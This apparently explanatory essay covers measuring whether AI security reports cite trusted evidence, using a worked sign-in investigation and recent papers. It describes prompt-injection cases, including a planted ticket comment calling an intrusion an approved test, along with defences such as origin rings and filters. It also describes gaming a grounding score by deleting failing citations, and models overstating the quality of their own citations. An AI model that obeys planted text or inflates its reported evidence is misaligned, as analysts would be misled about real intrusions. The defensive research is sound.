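Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest pass rate of the eight models in ResearchQA, at 84.5%, but only 69.0% of its quotations passed in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, where Claude Opus 5 reached 100%. The two tests used different documents, prompts and matching rules, so a pass rate depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. Zhang and colleagues also accept quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, which is reasonable for long sentences but can let a quotation pass even when it leaves out the word "not".

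### The sign-in report

The sign-in report uses a closed evidence set, so its lookup is simple. The software finds ten citations and compares their labels with the list of everything the assistant received: E1 to E5 and the operator's instruction, P. Nine resolve, but E9 matches nothing on the list. The assistant may have invented the label or meant to cite another item, and the software can't tell which without a quotation to search for.

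The 90% rate counts every citation, including repeats. Counting each label only once would give 86%, because the report cites seven different labels and six of them resolve. The rate also depends on including P in the list. If the list contained only E1 to E5, the software would report P as nonexistent, although the assistant did receive it. P should resolve here and fail later, when each item is classified as evidence or instruction. E9 should stay in the table with an empty target, since how to count it should be decided when the share is calculated.

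## Labelling evidence as trusted or untrusted, and as evidence or instruction

Citation grounding counts a citation only if it points to trusted evidence, so every item that a citation can resolve to needs two labels. One label covers the item's origin. The other covers whether the item records facts about the case or tells the system what to do or conclude. In the sign-in report, the labels produce four combinations:

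| | Records facts about the case | Tells the system what to do or conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted origin | E1 (sign-in log), E2 (security alert), E3 (inventory record) | P (operator's instruction) |
| Untrusted origin | E4 (browser identification string) | E5 (ticket comment) |

Only citations to E1, E2 and E3 count towards the share. P fails because it is an instruction, E4 because of its origin, and E5 for both reasons.

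A single scale from trusted to untrusted would lose this distinction. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection that gives every fragment of a model's input one of four origin numbers, or rings. Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user's input and any other content the deployment trusts, and ring 3 for untrusted content. P would go in ring 0, and E4 and E5 in ring 3. E1 to E3 would share ring 2 with the analyst's request for a report. That may be good enough for deciding what a model should obey, but the analyst's request is not evidence, so a measure of citation grounding would have to split ring 2, which is possible because the design allows extra rings.

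### Why the label should come from the delivery channel

The application that assembles the model's input fetched each piece itself, so it knows whether a piece came from the operator, the user, or a ticket or web page. Zhang and colleagues rely on this, so their labels require no judgement about what a text says. The model sees only the text, so if it assigned the labels, an attacker could write "verified by the security team" to try to get a more trusted label. False claims of authority often worked in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments.

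Zhang and colleagues also build the labels into the model. A standard language model decides how much one fragment of text should draw on another by comparing their contents, which gives each pair a score. The modified model adds a number that depends only on the two origins:

score = (content match) + B(origin of the reader, origin of the text read)

Before the final stage of training, B is zero for most pairs. It is strongly negative where the model's own output or the user's text would draw on ring 3, so a command in an untrusted page has little influence on the answer, however the attacker phrases it. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B followed planted instructions in 17% to 33% of cases on four test sets. Zhang and colleagues report a rate near zero for the modified model.

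These tests assume that the text has already been labelled correctly. In the main dataset, the researchers inserted a planted command into a trusted passage and labelled only the command as untrusted. A real application could identify the ticket system as the source of a ticket, but not which sentence in the ticket was planted. The paper suggests a simpler policy of putting all external content in ring 3 unless the deployer has a reason to trust it. This could hinder a security analyst, since the same suppression would presumably make it harder for the model to read untrusted text as evidence.

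The delivery channel is less useful for telling evidence from instructions. P arrives in the part of the input reserved for the operator, so software can label it as an instruction without reading it. E5 arrives as ordinary ticket data, and only its wording makes it an instruction. Mislabelling E5 as evidence wouldn't change the score, because its origin is untrusted anyway. Instructions that arrive through a trusted data channel are harder to handle, such as a company handbook page with an instruction for staff to treat sign-ins from the test network as approved. If software labelled that page as evidence, a citation to it would count, even though the page doesn't show where this sign-in came from.

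Software can reduce the problem by labelling fields by type. A timestamp can't contain an instruction, but a free-text field can, so free text from trusted channels needs a human reader or a search for instruction-like phrases. A phrase search is a weak defence against attackers, but it is more reasonable here because the author is a colleague with no motive to evade it.

### Trust by channel and writer

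The people who run a closed system can list every channel in advance and decide what each one is good for. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) does this for advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. It turns each piece of advice into a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis and the sources cited, and tests it against a plant profile that engineers wrote beforehand. The model also receives flags showing which sensors are trustworthy.

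Misra and colleagues hold that trust in evidence should depend on its source and provenance, whatever the model says about it. They want the evaluation software to distinguish five kinds of content: readings from trusted plant or simulator channels, retrieved documents, text typed in by users, out-of-date values, and unsupported assertions by the model. Advice that fails the evidence check gets no overall score, so a convincing explanation can't make up for a bad source.

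Including out-of-date values is useful because it shows that a trusted channel can deliver a value that no longer deserves trust. In the sign-in case, E3 might name the computer's previous owner. A trust rule can deal with this by setting a maximum age for each kind of record.

ADMITBench so far consists of a working evaluator and two plant profiles, one for a chemical reactor and one for a distillation column. Both profiles come from the same project, and the white paper reports no results from any model. It also warns that a mistake in a profile can produce a misleading verdict. The same risk applies to any trust rule written by hand. Fixing the rule in advance does not remove its mistakes, so they affect every analysis that uses it.

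For logs, the rule has to apply to each field separately, because one entry can contain both the server's data and an attacker's text. A workable rule for the sign-in report might be to trust a field if company equipment or an identified employee wrote its value and company systems delivered it.

This rule still has a gap. If the ticket system showed that E5 came from a named employee's account, E5 would pass on origin and fail only because it is an instruction. But the investigation is about whether someone has stolen an account, so anything the suspect account wrote, including comments, emails and inventory edits, should lose its trusted label for this case. The rule's author can add this exception before scoring starts if they anticipate it.

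### Trust by publisher on the open web

Nobody can list every channel on the open web, so one substitute is to ask who published a page and how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) call this difficulty the content-injection barrier in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*. They applied it to chatbots with web search that answered questions about political parties in the United States and Japan.

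The classification has several steps. Software first compares the cited domain with a list of the party's official sites, which count as primary sources. For every other page, two search-enabled models receive the address and the domain's registration record and name the type of publisher. If the models disagree, a researcher decides. Rival parties form a group of their own, and the other types map onto three barriers:

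| Barrier | Publishers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Social platforms, personal sites | Users or owners publish freely |
| Medium | News media, other companies | Editors stand in the way, but may have interests |
| High | Universities, governments | Authors must be neutral, and manipulation is difficult |

Who published a page is a better guide to whether it can be trusted than how it looks. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites the "Doppelganger" operation, in which propagandists built more than 700 fake news sites that copied the design of real ones. Such a site could pass a check of its style, but a check of who owns the domain might catch it.

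The 2026 study collected 3,861 answers in May of that year from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 almost never cited low-barrier sources (0.1% of citations or less in both countries), whereas they made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations on US parties and 17.2% on Japanese ones. The researchers also varied the political views and knowledge of the supposed user, which made almost no difference to the mix of sources. The party in question made a large difference in the US:

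| System | Republican Party: its own sites | Republican Party: medium-barrier sites | Opposition parties: their own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 21.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 58.5% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 21.3% |

Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted material. The US figures support this only weakly, because they compare one very large party with a group of four, three of them small. The 2025 study, which looked at parties individually, found that both major US parties had relatively few citations to their own sites. The gap may therefore depend more on how much others write about a party than on whether it governs. For GPT-5, about two-thirds of the citations on the Republican Party must have come from universities, governments or rival parties, whose sites, like the party's own, are hard for an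 outsider to publish on.

Neither study planted any content, so the shares measure attackers' opportunity, not their success rate. The categories are also broad, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that its method doesn't distinguish peer-reviewed articles from preprints, or one newspaper from another. A site that is hard to publish on isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a party controls its own pages, so they are hard to tamper with but likely to flatter the party.

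For citation grounding, the scheme can still serve as a trust rule if the evaluator decides beforehand what barrier is acceptable. Scores should be reported with a date because they can change between measurements. In September 2025, 7.2% of GPT-5's citations on Japanese parties came from low-barrier sources, and in May 2026 almost none did, though the questions and the list of parties had also changed.

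### Trust by a quality score

A third approach scores the page itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DataRecycle*, built a system that collects figures from the web into tables, for instance to compare countries' solar capacity. When pages disagree, the system weights each value by a trust score for its page:

trust = σ(1.2 × citations + 3.0 × density + 0.6 × neutrality − 1.2)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The citation term is tanh((links + 2 × academic references) / 5), which rises quickly and then levels off near 1. Density is the proportion of words that are names or numbers, excluding common words such as "the". Neutrality is 1 minus the strength of the page's emotional tone, raised to the power 1.5.

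The writer of a page controls every input to this formula. A fabricated page with five invented references in academic format, a neutral tone and a density of 40% would score 0.85. A genuine official notice with an equally neutral tone, no references and a density of 20% would score 0.50, so the system would give the fabricated figure 1.7 times the weight of the real one.

Liu and colleagues say that the score is a heuristic for deciding which sources to look at first, not a probability that a claim is correct. They also found that changing any one weight by 30% barely altered the ranking of pages, but this doesn't show whether highly ranked pages are more reliable. The system keeps the address and the supporting sentence for every value, so a user can throw out a bad source by hand. That makes the score tolerable for sorting a reading list. As a trust rule, it has the weakness that labelling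 by channel is meant to avoid, because a page can score higher by using the right kind of wording.

### Summaries inherit the labels of their sources

Suppose the assistant first summarizes the ticket in a note, and the final report cites the note. The company's assistant wrote the note and the company's database stored it, so a rule based only on the last writer would accept the note, including the stranger's claim. To prevent this, a summary has to keep the labels of all its sources.

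Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give an exact rule for AI agents that run continuously and store notes for later use. Each item receives a tag on arrival that records the channel, the sender and the device. Anything that the system derives from several items then receives all of their tags:

tags(summary) = tags(input 1) ∪ tags(input 2) ∪ … ∪ tags(input n)

The symbol ∪ means "combined with". A derived item is trusted only if all its tags are on the trusted list, and an item with no tags is untrusted. A summary of E1 and E2 is therefore trusted, but adding E5 to the inputs makes it untrusted, even if the summary never mentions the comment. The same rule applies to the model's own output, so a planted sentence remains untrusted after the model paraphrases it.

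A drawback of Maloyan and Namiot's rule is that tags only accumulate. The rule counts everything that has appeared in the model's input since the session began as a source of whatever the model writes next. Once the sign-in assistant has read E4, every later note carries the attacker's tag, even one that is only about the server's log. In a long investigation, hardly anything except the original records would still count as trusted. The owner can give a single-use approval for a specific action despite its tags, but someone who has to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests. Maloyan and Namiot haven't yet measured how much useful work their rule would block.

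The report can limit the spread of untrusted labels by citing original items instead of notes about them, since an original item such as E1 keeps its own label whatever else the assistant read. The software can also summarise trusted records in a separate session that never receives the untrusted ones. A more selective rule would drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the summary, but that requires testing how each source influenced every note.

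### Trust depends on the claim

So far each item has had one label. Logs show why this is a simplification, because the server's record of an attacker's text is reliable in one respect and worthless in another:

| Claim in the report | Item cited | Trustworthy for this claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The server received a browser string that names Chrome on Windows | E4 | Yes |
| The visitor used Chrome on Windows | E4 | No |
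| The ticket contains a comment calling the event an approved test | E5 | Yes |
| The event was an approved test | E5 | No |

The server reliably records what it received, but it can't verify whether the sender told the truth. With one label per item, the measure doesn't distinguish between citing an item to show what was received and citing it to show that the content is true. A report that cites E5 to warn of a suspicious comment loses as much credit as one that presents the comment as true. An assistant can therefore score low while doing exactly what an analyst would want.

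One fix is to give the record and its content separate identifiers, so that the assistant can cite either the fact that a string was received or the string's content. But an assistant could still cite the trusted identifier for the wrong claim, and nobody would notice without reading the claim. Labelling every pair of item and claim would be more accurate, but it would remove the measure's main advantage, which is that software can compute it without interpreting the analysis.

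Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, faced the same difficulty when defending security assistants against planted text. Analysts must extract indicators of compromise, which are web addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that show where else an attacker has been. A filter that deletes suspicious text can protect the incident summary but leave the list of indicators incomplete.

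StateFence therefore processes the same evidence differently for each task, and chooses how before the model runs. For summaries, it decodes hidden text, deletes lines that match phrases such as "do not escalate", and passes on the rest as short facts with their source and trust level. For indicators, it searches the original evidence for anything shaped like an address or a file fingerprint. It also undoes common disguises, such as "hxxp" for "http", and gives the model these candidates separately from the cleaned facts.

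Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested this on 64 attacked cases for each task and model. The table gives the average share of true indicators that the model recovered. The broad filter is StateFence's own summary filter, deliberately applied to the wrong task. For each model, the public filter is the best of three existing products or methods.

| Model | No defence | Broad filter | Best public filter | StateFence |
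|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 62% | 52% | 95% | 94% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 51% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 57% | 98% | 98% |

For three of the four models, the attacks did almost no damage to this task, while the broad filter did a great deal. The filter helped with summaries, raising the share that succeeded from between 77% and 92% without a defence, depending on the model, to between 94% and 97%. These results strongly support treating the tasks differently, but the case for choosing StateFence over its competitors is weaker because the best public filter did about as well on indicators. That comparison slightly favours the public filters, since the researchers picked the best one for each model after seeing the results.

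The study also includes a rule that combines trusted and untrusted evidence. When StateFence grades an alert's severity, it forces the grade to "critical" if trusted items mention a global administrator and "impossible travel" (sign-ins from places too far apart for one traveller), and any item, trusted or not, mentions access to mail or files or a stolen session token. Untrusted text can therefore help trigger the rule but can't trigger it alone. With the full set of rules and filters, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 88% of attacked alerts correctly, up from 47%. Filtering alone lowered the figure to 27%, apparently because it removed context that the model needed. The gain may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand around phrases that fit their scenarios, and the test software supplied the trust labels.

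The trust rule should therefore state which task it applies to. If E5 contained a web address, a list of indicators should include the address and cite E5 as the place where it appeared. A rule written for incident summaries would count that citation as a failure.

### When a trusted site is the wrong source

The same problem arises on the open web. In the answers that Mochizuki and colleagues collected in 2025, many citations about US parties led to the American Presidency Project, a university archive of presidential speeches and official papers. The archive counts as a high-barrier source, and an outsider would struggle to plant a forged speech there. A citation to it is good evidence that a president said something, but it doesn't show that the statement was true.

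An authentic speech can also be out of date. The 2026 questions asked for each party's current position, which a speech from an earlier campaign may no longer reflect. Suzgun and colleagues' question about Indian sailors had a similar problem.

The most official source is also not always the best one. Mochizuki and colleagues consider a party's own site desirable for questions about its policies, but note that organisations tend to present themselves favourably. For a product, they recommend citing independent reviews alongside the manufacturer's site. A rule that bases trust on how hard it is to publish in a source would rank many of those reviews low, because anyone can post one. The manufacturer's site may be the right source for a product's weight but a poor one for whether the product works.

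Software can easily check some of these mismatches. Liu and colleagues store each figure with the entity it describes, the quantity measured, the time, the scope and the unit. In one of their examples, two reports give Germany's solar capacity as 116.8 gigawatts and 32.5 gigawatts. The stored quantities resolve the apparent contradiction, because the larger figure is the total installed and the smaller is what the country added in a year. A report that cited the smaller figure as the total would be wrong even if the figure came from the most trusted site in the collection.

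## Calculating the share of citations that point to trusted evidence

Once every citation has a target and every target has its two labels, the score is a simple fraction:

G = (citations that resolve to an item labelled as trusted and not as instruction text) / (all citations in the analysis)

G ranges from 0 to 1 and is undefined when an analysis contains no citations. This is a working definition, and several of its choices affect the result. For example, a citation that matches nothing stays in the denominator, and an item cited three times counts three times.

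In law, Ovcharov (2026) defines citation grounding differently in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, as the share of an answer's statute citations that appear in a database built from Ukrainian court decisions. This measures only whether the cited law exists, so a citation to a real but irrelevant law still gets full credit.

Ovcharov's results also show how much such a score depends on the list behind it. He scored the same 400 answers from four models against two versions of the database. The models averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 with the first version, which had about 467,000 citation records, and between 0.99 and 1.00 with the second, made ten weeks later from 331 million records. For a fifth system, he looked up all 54 distinct citations that the first version had rejected, and every one named a real article of law. G has the same weakness if its evidence list is incomplete. The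 second version overwrote the first, so nobody can repeat the original measurement. Anyone who publishes G should keep the evidence list and labels used to calculate it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to G. Three language models read records of what AI agents had done and answered questions about them, quoting the passages they relied on. A fixed rule then labelled each quotation by its source. Quotations from tool outputs or from material outside the agent's software earned credit, but quotations from the agent's own statements did not. The share of citations that earned credit was 69%, 41% and 48% for the three models.

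Under the rule, 4%, 7% and 15% of the three models' quotations matched nothing in the material, and Dai and colleagues kept these in the denominator. Dropping them would have raised the three scores to about 72%, 44% and 56%. The third model would have gained the most because it had the highest share of unmatched quotations. G keeps unresolved citations in the denominator to avoid rewarding models for them.

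The three models in this study also labelled their own citations, and overstated the share that were good by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. This is another reason not to let a model label its own citations when calculating G. Human annotators agreed with the fixed rule on 82 of 100 sampled citations, so it wasn't perfect either.

### The score of the sign-in report

Six of the sign-in report's ten citations point to E1, E2 or E3, so G is 0.60. Other ways of counting give different results for the same report:

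| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every citation | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Drop the unresolved citation (E9) | 6/9 | 0.67 |
| Count each cited item once | 3/7 | 0.43 |
| Count each item once and drop E9 | 3/6 | 0.50 |

The first rule gives the chance that a citation picked at random points to trusted evidence, which here is 60%. Counting each item once describes the range of sources instead, so the ticket comment gets as much weight as the sign-in log, even though the report cites the log three times.

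The two ways of counting can give very different results when a system cites the same few documents repeatedly. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes structured arguments that a product meets the EU's cybersecurity rules. Its 70 arguments contained 307 references to 42 different sources, or about seven references per source. One wrong label on a frequently cited source could therefore misclassify many citations.

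The trust rule can matter more than the counting rule, and G means little without it. When Mochizuki and colleagues asked chatbots about political parties in 2025, 25% to 45% of the citations in the US answers led to the party's own website. About 30% of citations overall led to sites where almost anyone can publish. Assuming that every link resolved, G for the US answers would be between 0.25 and 0.45 if we trusted only the party's site. G for all the answers would be about 0.70 if we rejected only the sites where almost anyone can publish. In *Hearsay*, accepting only material written outside the agent's software would have cut the three models' scores to between 16% and 22%.

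### How certain the score is

For the sign-in report itself, 0.60 is exact given the labels, because the software counted every citation. Uncertainty arises when someone uses the ten citations to estimate how the assistant usually cites. A common way to express it for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share, n is the number of citations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

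[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the limits are about 0.31 and 0.83, so ten citations are too few to tell whether an assistant cites trusted evidence a third of the time or four times in five. Even if all ten citations pointed to trusted evidence, the lower limit would be about 0.72.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that the citations are independent, and citations in one report aren't. Three of the ten point to E1 and share its label, so if investigators found that the intruder controlled the server that wrote the log, all three would stop counting as trusted and G would fall to 0.30. All ten also come from the same prompt, evidence and model run. The model's earlier citations are part of its input when it writes the later ones, so it may repeat a bad choice.

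Sampling many reports helps, but the number of citations is still larger than the amount of independent information. A standard approximation divides the number of citations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of citations per report and ρ measures how strongly citations in the same report succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If 100 reports have ten citations each and ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 citations provide about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin of error around a score of 0.60 grows from about three percentage points to about six.

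A simpler method is to treat the report as the unit and estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which avoids guessing ρ. Ovcharov did this with his 100 legal questions. He drew 100 questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated each model's average. He repeated this 5,000 times to see how much the averages varied. None of the six pairs of models differed clearly at the 95% level with either version of the database. An earlier version of his paper had ranked the systems without this check.

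Rerunning an assistant on the same cases is no substitute for testing it on new ones. When Canale repeated a run with the model's random variation set to zero, the model gave all 169 alerts the same verdicts as before. Counting both runs would have doubled the apparent sample size without adding any information.

### Averaging reports or pooling citations

You can combine several reports into one score by averaging or pooling. Averaging takes the mean of the reports' G scores, so every report has equal weight. Pooling divides the total number of citations to trusted evidence by the total number of citations, so reports with more citations have more weight. For example, suppose the sign-in report scores 6/10 and a second report has only one citation, which points to trusted evidence. The average is 0.80, and the pooled score is 7/11, or 0.64.

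The choice can reverse a ranking. Ovcharov published averages, along with the counts needed to work out the pooled scores. These are the results from his first database:

| Model | Average over answers | All citations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 354/483 = 0.733 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 334/424 = 0.788 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 299/386 = 0.775 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 281/361 = 0.778 |

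Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first by one method and last by the other because its answers with many citations scored worse than those with few. We can conclude little about the models from these results, since the first database was missing so many real laws, but the same arithmetic would apply to G.

Averages are sensitive to short reports. One answer in Ovcharov's study cited a single law, on the rights of a suspect in detention. The first database didn't contain that law, so the answer scored zero and affected the average as much as an answer with a dozen citations. Pooling all the citations has the opposite weakness, since a few very long reports can dominate the total. The average is better for someone who will rely on one report at a time, and the pooled score is better for someone who wants to know how many of a system's citations are bad.

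Reports with no citations don't affect the pooled score, but an average needs a rule for them. Ovcharov's formula gives them a score of 1, although he left them out of the published averages. His fifth system, LEX Chat, cited no law in 21 of its 100 answers and averaged 0.873 over the rest. Scoring the 21 as 1 would raise its average to 0.90, and scoring them as 0 would lower it to 0.69. If the same rule applied to all five systems, LEX Chat would be first in one case and last in the other. (Ovcharov excluded it from his comparisons for another reason: it searches the same court records that the database came from.)

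Leaving the score undefined is the most honest choice for a single report with no citations, because there is nothing to score. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a similar rate, the share of a model's quotations that appear word for word in an accident report. An undefined score becomes a problem when someone compares two systems and one of them often cites nothing.

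### How the score can rise with no better analysis

G depends only on the citations that remain in the finished text, so removing a citation can improve it as easily as finding better evidence. Suppose that the sign-in report makes 12 claims, ten with one citation each and two with none. The following edits leave its verdict, "approved test activity", unchanged:

| Edit | G | Claims without a citation |
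|---|---|---|
| None | 6/10 = 0.60 | 2 of 12 |
| Delete the citation to E5 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3 of 12 |
| Add four trivial claims that cite E1 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 2 of 16 |
| Delete all four citations that fail | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6 of 12 |
| Delete every citation | Undefined | 12 of 12 |

Deleting the citation to E5 is the most worrying of these, because the assistant may still be relying on the ticket comment for its verdict, and the reader can no longer see where the idea of an approved test came from. The trivial claims could be true statements such as "the log records the time of the sign-in". They would not harm the analysis, but they would lower the share of bad citations without removing any.

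This can happen without anyone gaming the score. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, found it while testing a change to a prompt. Their program, Tantular Cyber, uses conventional scanners to find security flaws in source code and a small language model on the user's computer to explain them in Indonesian. An explanation passes the grounding check if every code name and line number it cites appears in the material the model received. The grounding rate is the share of explanations that pass, rather than a share of citations, but it had the same problem with explanations that cited nothing.

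| Prompt | Passed | Failed | Cited nothing | Rate without those that cited nothing | Rate with them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45 | 35 | 0 | 45/80 = 0.56 | 45/80 = 0.56 |
| Concise | 52 | 20 | 8 | 52/72 = 0.72 | 52/80 = 0.65 |

The concise prompt appeared to raise the rate by 16 percentage points. Nearly half of that increase came from leaving out the eight explanations that cited nothing. Even the full 16 points could have been chance (p = 0.087), and the 80 explanations weren't independent tests because they covered only 40 findings. The concise prompt also made the advice on fixing the flaw worse in 12 paired cases and better in none, and Ghifiardi and Rachman rejected the prompt. In their next test, they will count an explanation that cites nothing as a failure.

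That rule suits Tantular Cyber, where the scanner has always found something to cite, but it would be too harsh on an assistant that sometimes has no relevant evidence and says so.

Giving models a better source can raise the score without improving their answers. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues gave the models a second record of each agent's run, written by separate software that the agent didn't control. The share of citations to outside material rose by 12 points for one model and by five for each of the others, but the rate at which the models identified the fault in the run changed by two points or less. In a further set of runs, the first model cited outside material six points more often and identified the fault six points less often. The second record made cheating easier to catch only when software compared it directly with the first record.

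Nanyonga and colleagues found a similar result with a very small model that extracted safety information from 300 accident reports. When the software selected worked examples similar to each report, instead of using the same four every time, the share of word-for-word quotations rose from 54.0% to 59.5%. The accuracy of the extracted information barely changed (0.75 points, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 2.40), and fewer responses met the required format.

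A score like G can also stay the same when citations improve. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares models before and after training on worked examples of reasoning from conflicting evidence. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the training raised the citations' coverage of the approved supporting documents by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Citation precision, here the share of cited documents that were on the approved list, changed by only −0.003. It was already high because the untrained models cited few documents. Similarly, if an assistant learned to cite all the relevant logs instead of one, its coverage would rise but G could stay the same.

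### Figures to publish with the score

Four counts make most of these changes visible: total citations, uncited claims, unresolved citations and, for a set of reports, the number of reports with no citations. For the sign-in report, a complete statement would be "G = 0.60 (6 of 10 citations), one unresolved, 2 of 12 claims uncited". If someone deleted the four failing citations, it would become "G = 1.00 (6 of 6), none unresolved, 6 of 12 claims uncited", and a reader would have reason to ask why half the claims had no citation.

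In the study of product-safety arguments, 307 of 356 pieces of stated evidence (86.2%) had a link to a source. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* treats the other 49 as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation. Some of these documents may not exist, but a link would also be missing if the document existed and the system failed to find or link it. Someone has to search the company's files to tell which happened.

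Reporting G separately from the share of claims that have a citation is more useful to anyone who has to fix the system, because a merged score hides the cause of a low result. *DREAM* (2026), a method for grading AI research reports, measures how many claims have a citation and how faithful the cited claims are to their sources, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b), and it stays low if either number is low. If G replaced faithfulness in this formula, a report with a G of 1 and citations on a fifth of its claims would score 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.60. This removes the reward for citing very little. But a report with citations on every claim and a G of 0.20 would also score 0.33, and it would need quite different repairs.

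None of the four counts would detect the trivial claims. The number of citations would rise from 10 to 14 and the share of uncited claims would fall, which looks like an improvement. Detecting the trivial claims requires judging which claims matter to the verdict.

For some uses, it helps to also flag whether a report contains any bad citations. Kabra and colleagues scored whole answers this way because they considered any invented citation unacceptable at Bloomberg. Without the flag, a report with a G of 0.95 could seem well cited even if its one bad citation supports its main conclusion.

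### Counting claims instead of citations

The nearest published measure that combines trust with support is credible groundedness, from Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. Its denominator is the number of claims:

credible groundedness = (claims that credible sources support) / (all claims checked)

Vykopal and colleagues tested four chat assistants with web search in the second half of 2025. They used 100 statements that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put each statement to each assistant in six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who already believed it, for a total of 600 conversations per assistant.

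They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades the reliability of about 8,000 sites, and counted government sites and research publications as credible. A language model split each answer into small factual claims. For each claim, software found the five most similar passages in the cited pages. The model then judged whether those passages supported the claim, separately for credible and non-credible sources.

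The study also reports a credibility rate, which is closer to G. This is the share of cited sources that are credible, excluding sites with no rating. The table gives both measures with their 95% margins, and the share of claims that at least one cited source supported.

| Assistant | Credibility rate (sources) | Supported by any source (claims) | Credible groundedness (claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
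| Perplexity | 86.3% ± 1.7 | 86.0% ± 1.2 | 81.1% ± 1.8 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% ± 2.1 | 74.1% ± 1.9 | 71.6% ± 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% ± 1.6 | 82.8% ± 1.2 | 77.3% ± 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% ± 1.5 | 84.5% ± 1.0 | 75.5% ± 1.8 |

Qwen Chat ranks second by sources and last by claims. It leads GPT-4o by sources and trails it by claims, both by more than the margins of error, although its deficit to GPT-5 is less certain. Its two ranks differ mainly because it made more claims that none of its sources supported, which a share of sources doesn't measure. It also cited the highest proportion of unrated sites. The credibility rate excludes these sites, whereas G would keep them in the denominator and, if only listed sites are trusted, count them as failures.

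GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored higher on credible groundedness, which counts claims, than on credibility rate, which counts sources. A claim needs only one credible source to count in full, so adding a weak source lowers the credibility rate but not credible groundedness. That is reasonable for judging whether a claim has good backing, but less reassuring in a security investigation, where an attacker may have written the weak source.

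Both measures are averages, so they make rare failures look small. About 2% of the rated sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited were non-credible, but 14% and 15% of their conversations cited at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sources, but in the answers where it did, those sources supported around 60% of the factual claims.

In the sign-in report, suppose that every trusted citation supports its claim except the one on the verdict, which cites a log that contains nothing about approval. Trusted evidence then supports five of the 12 claims, or 0.42, compared with a G of 0.60. Deleting the citation to E5 doesn't change this claim-based score, and neither does adding a second citation to a claim that already has good support. Deleting every citation lowers it to zero. Adding the four trivial claims still raises it, to 9/16, or 0.56, because they count in both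 the numerator and the denominator. *VeriGraph* (2026) uses a similar claim-based rate for AI data analysis and reports it next to scores for correctness and completeness, since the denominator includes only the claims the model made.

Counting claims also loses G's main advantage, which is that software can compute it without interpreting the analysis. It requires a rule for uncited text as well. Vykopal and colleagues compared uncited passages with every source in the conversation, so a claim could count as supported even if the assistant cited nothing for it. This rule is lenient, because readers would have to search all the sources themselves to check such a claim.

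One of their results suggests that it is hard to keep the judgements consistent. For Qwen Chat's answers on health, credible sources supported 80.8% of claims, while sources of any kind supported only 77.3%. Every credible source is also a source, so the first figure can't exceed the second if both cover the same claims and the judgements agree. The judging model may have judged some claims differently when it saw a different selection of passages, or the two averages may cover different sets of answers.

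## Checking that a cited passage supports the claim

Six of the sign-in report's ten citations point to trusted evidence, but only four of those six support the sentences that cite them. E1 doesn't support the verdict because it records no approval. Another sentence cites E3 for the claim that the computer is a test machine, but E3 is an inventory record that lists only the computer's model, owner and department. The share of citations that are both trusted and supporting is therefore 4/10, compared with a G of 6/10.

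### How the check works

The check starts with the claims and citations from the extraction stage. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "it came from a new device" becomes "the sign-in came from a new device". Some claims also need splitting. "The owner signed in at 03:12 from a new device" contains three assertions, and a log might support only the time and the device.

The evaluator then fetches the cited passage, preferably from a copy saved during the run, as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does. The 100-word passages that Gao and colleagues used are quick to check, but if a citation points to a whole web page, the judge may have to search thousands of words.

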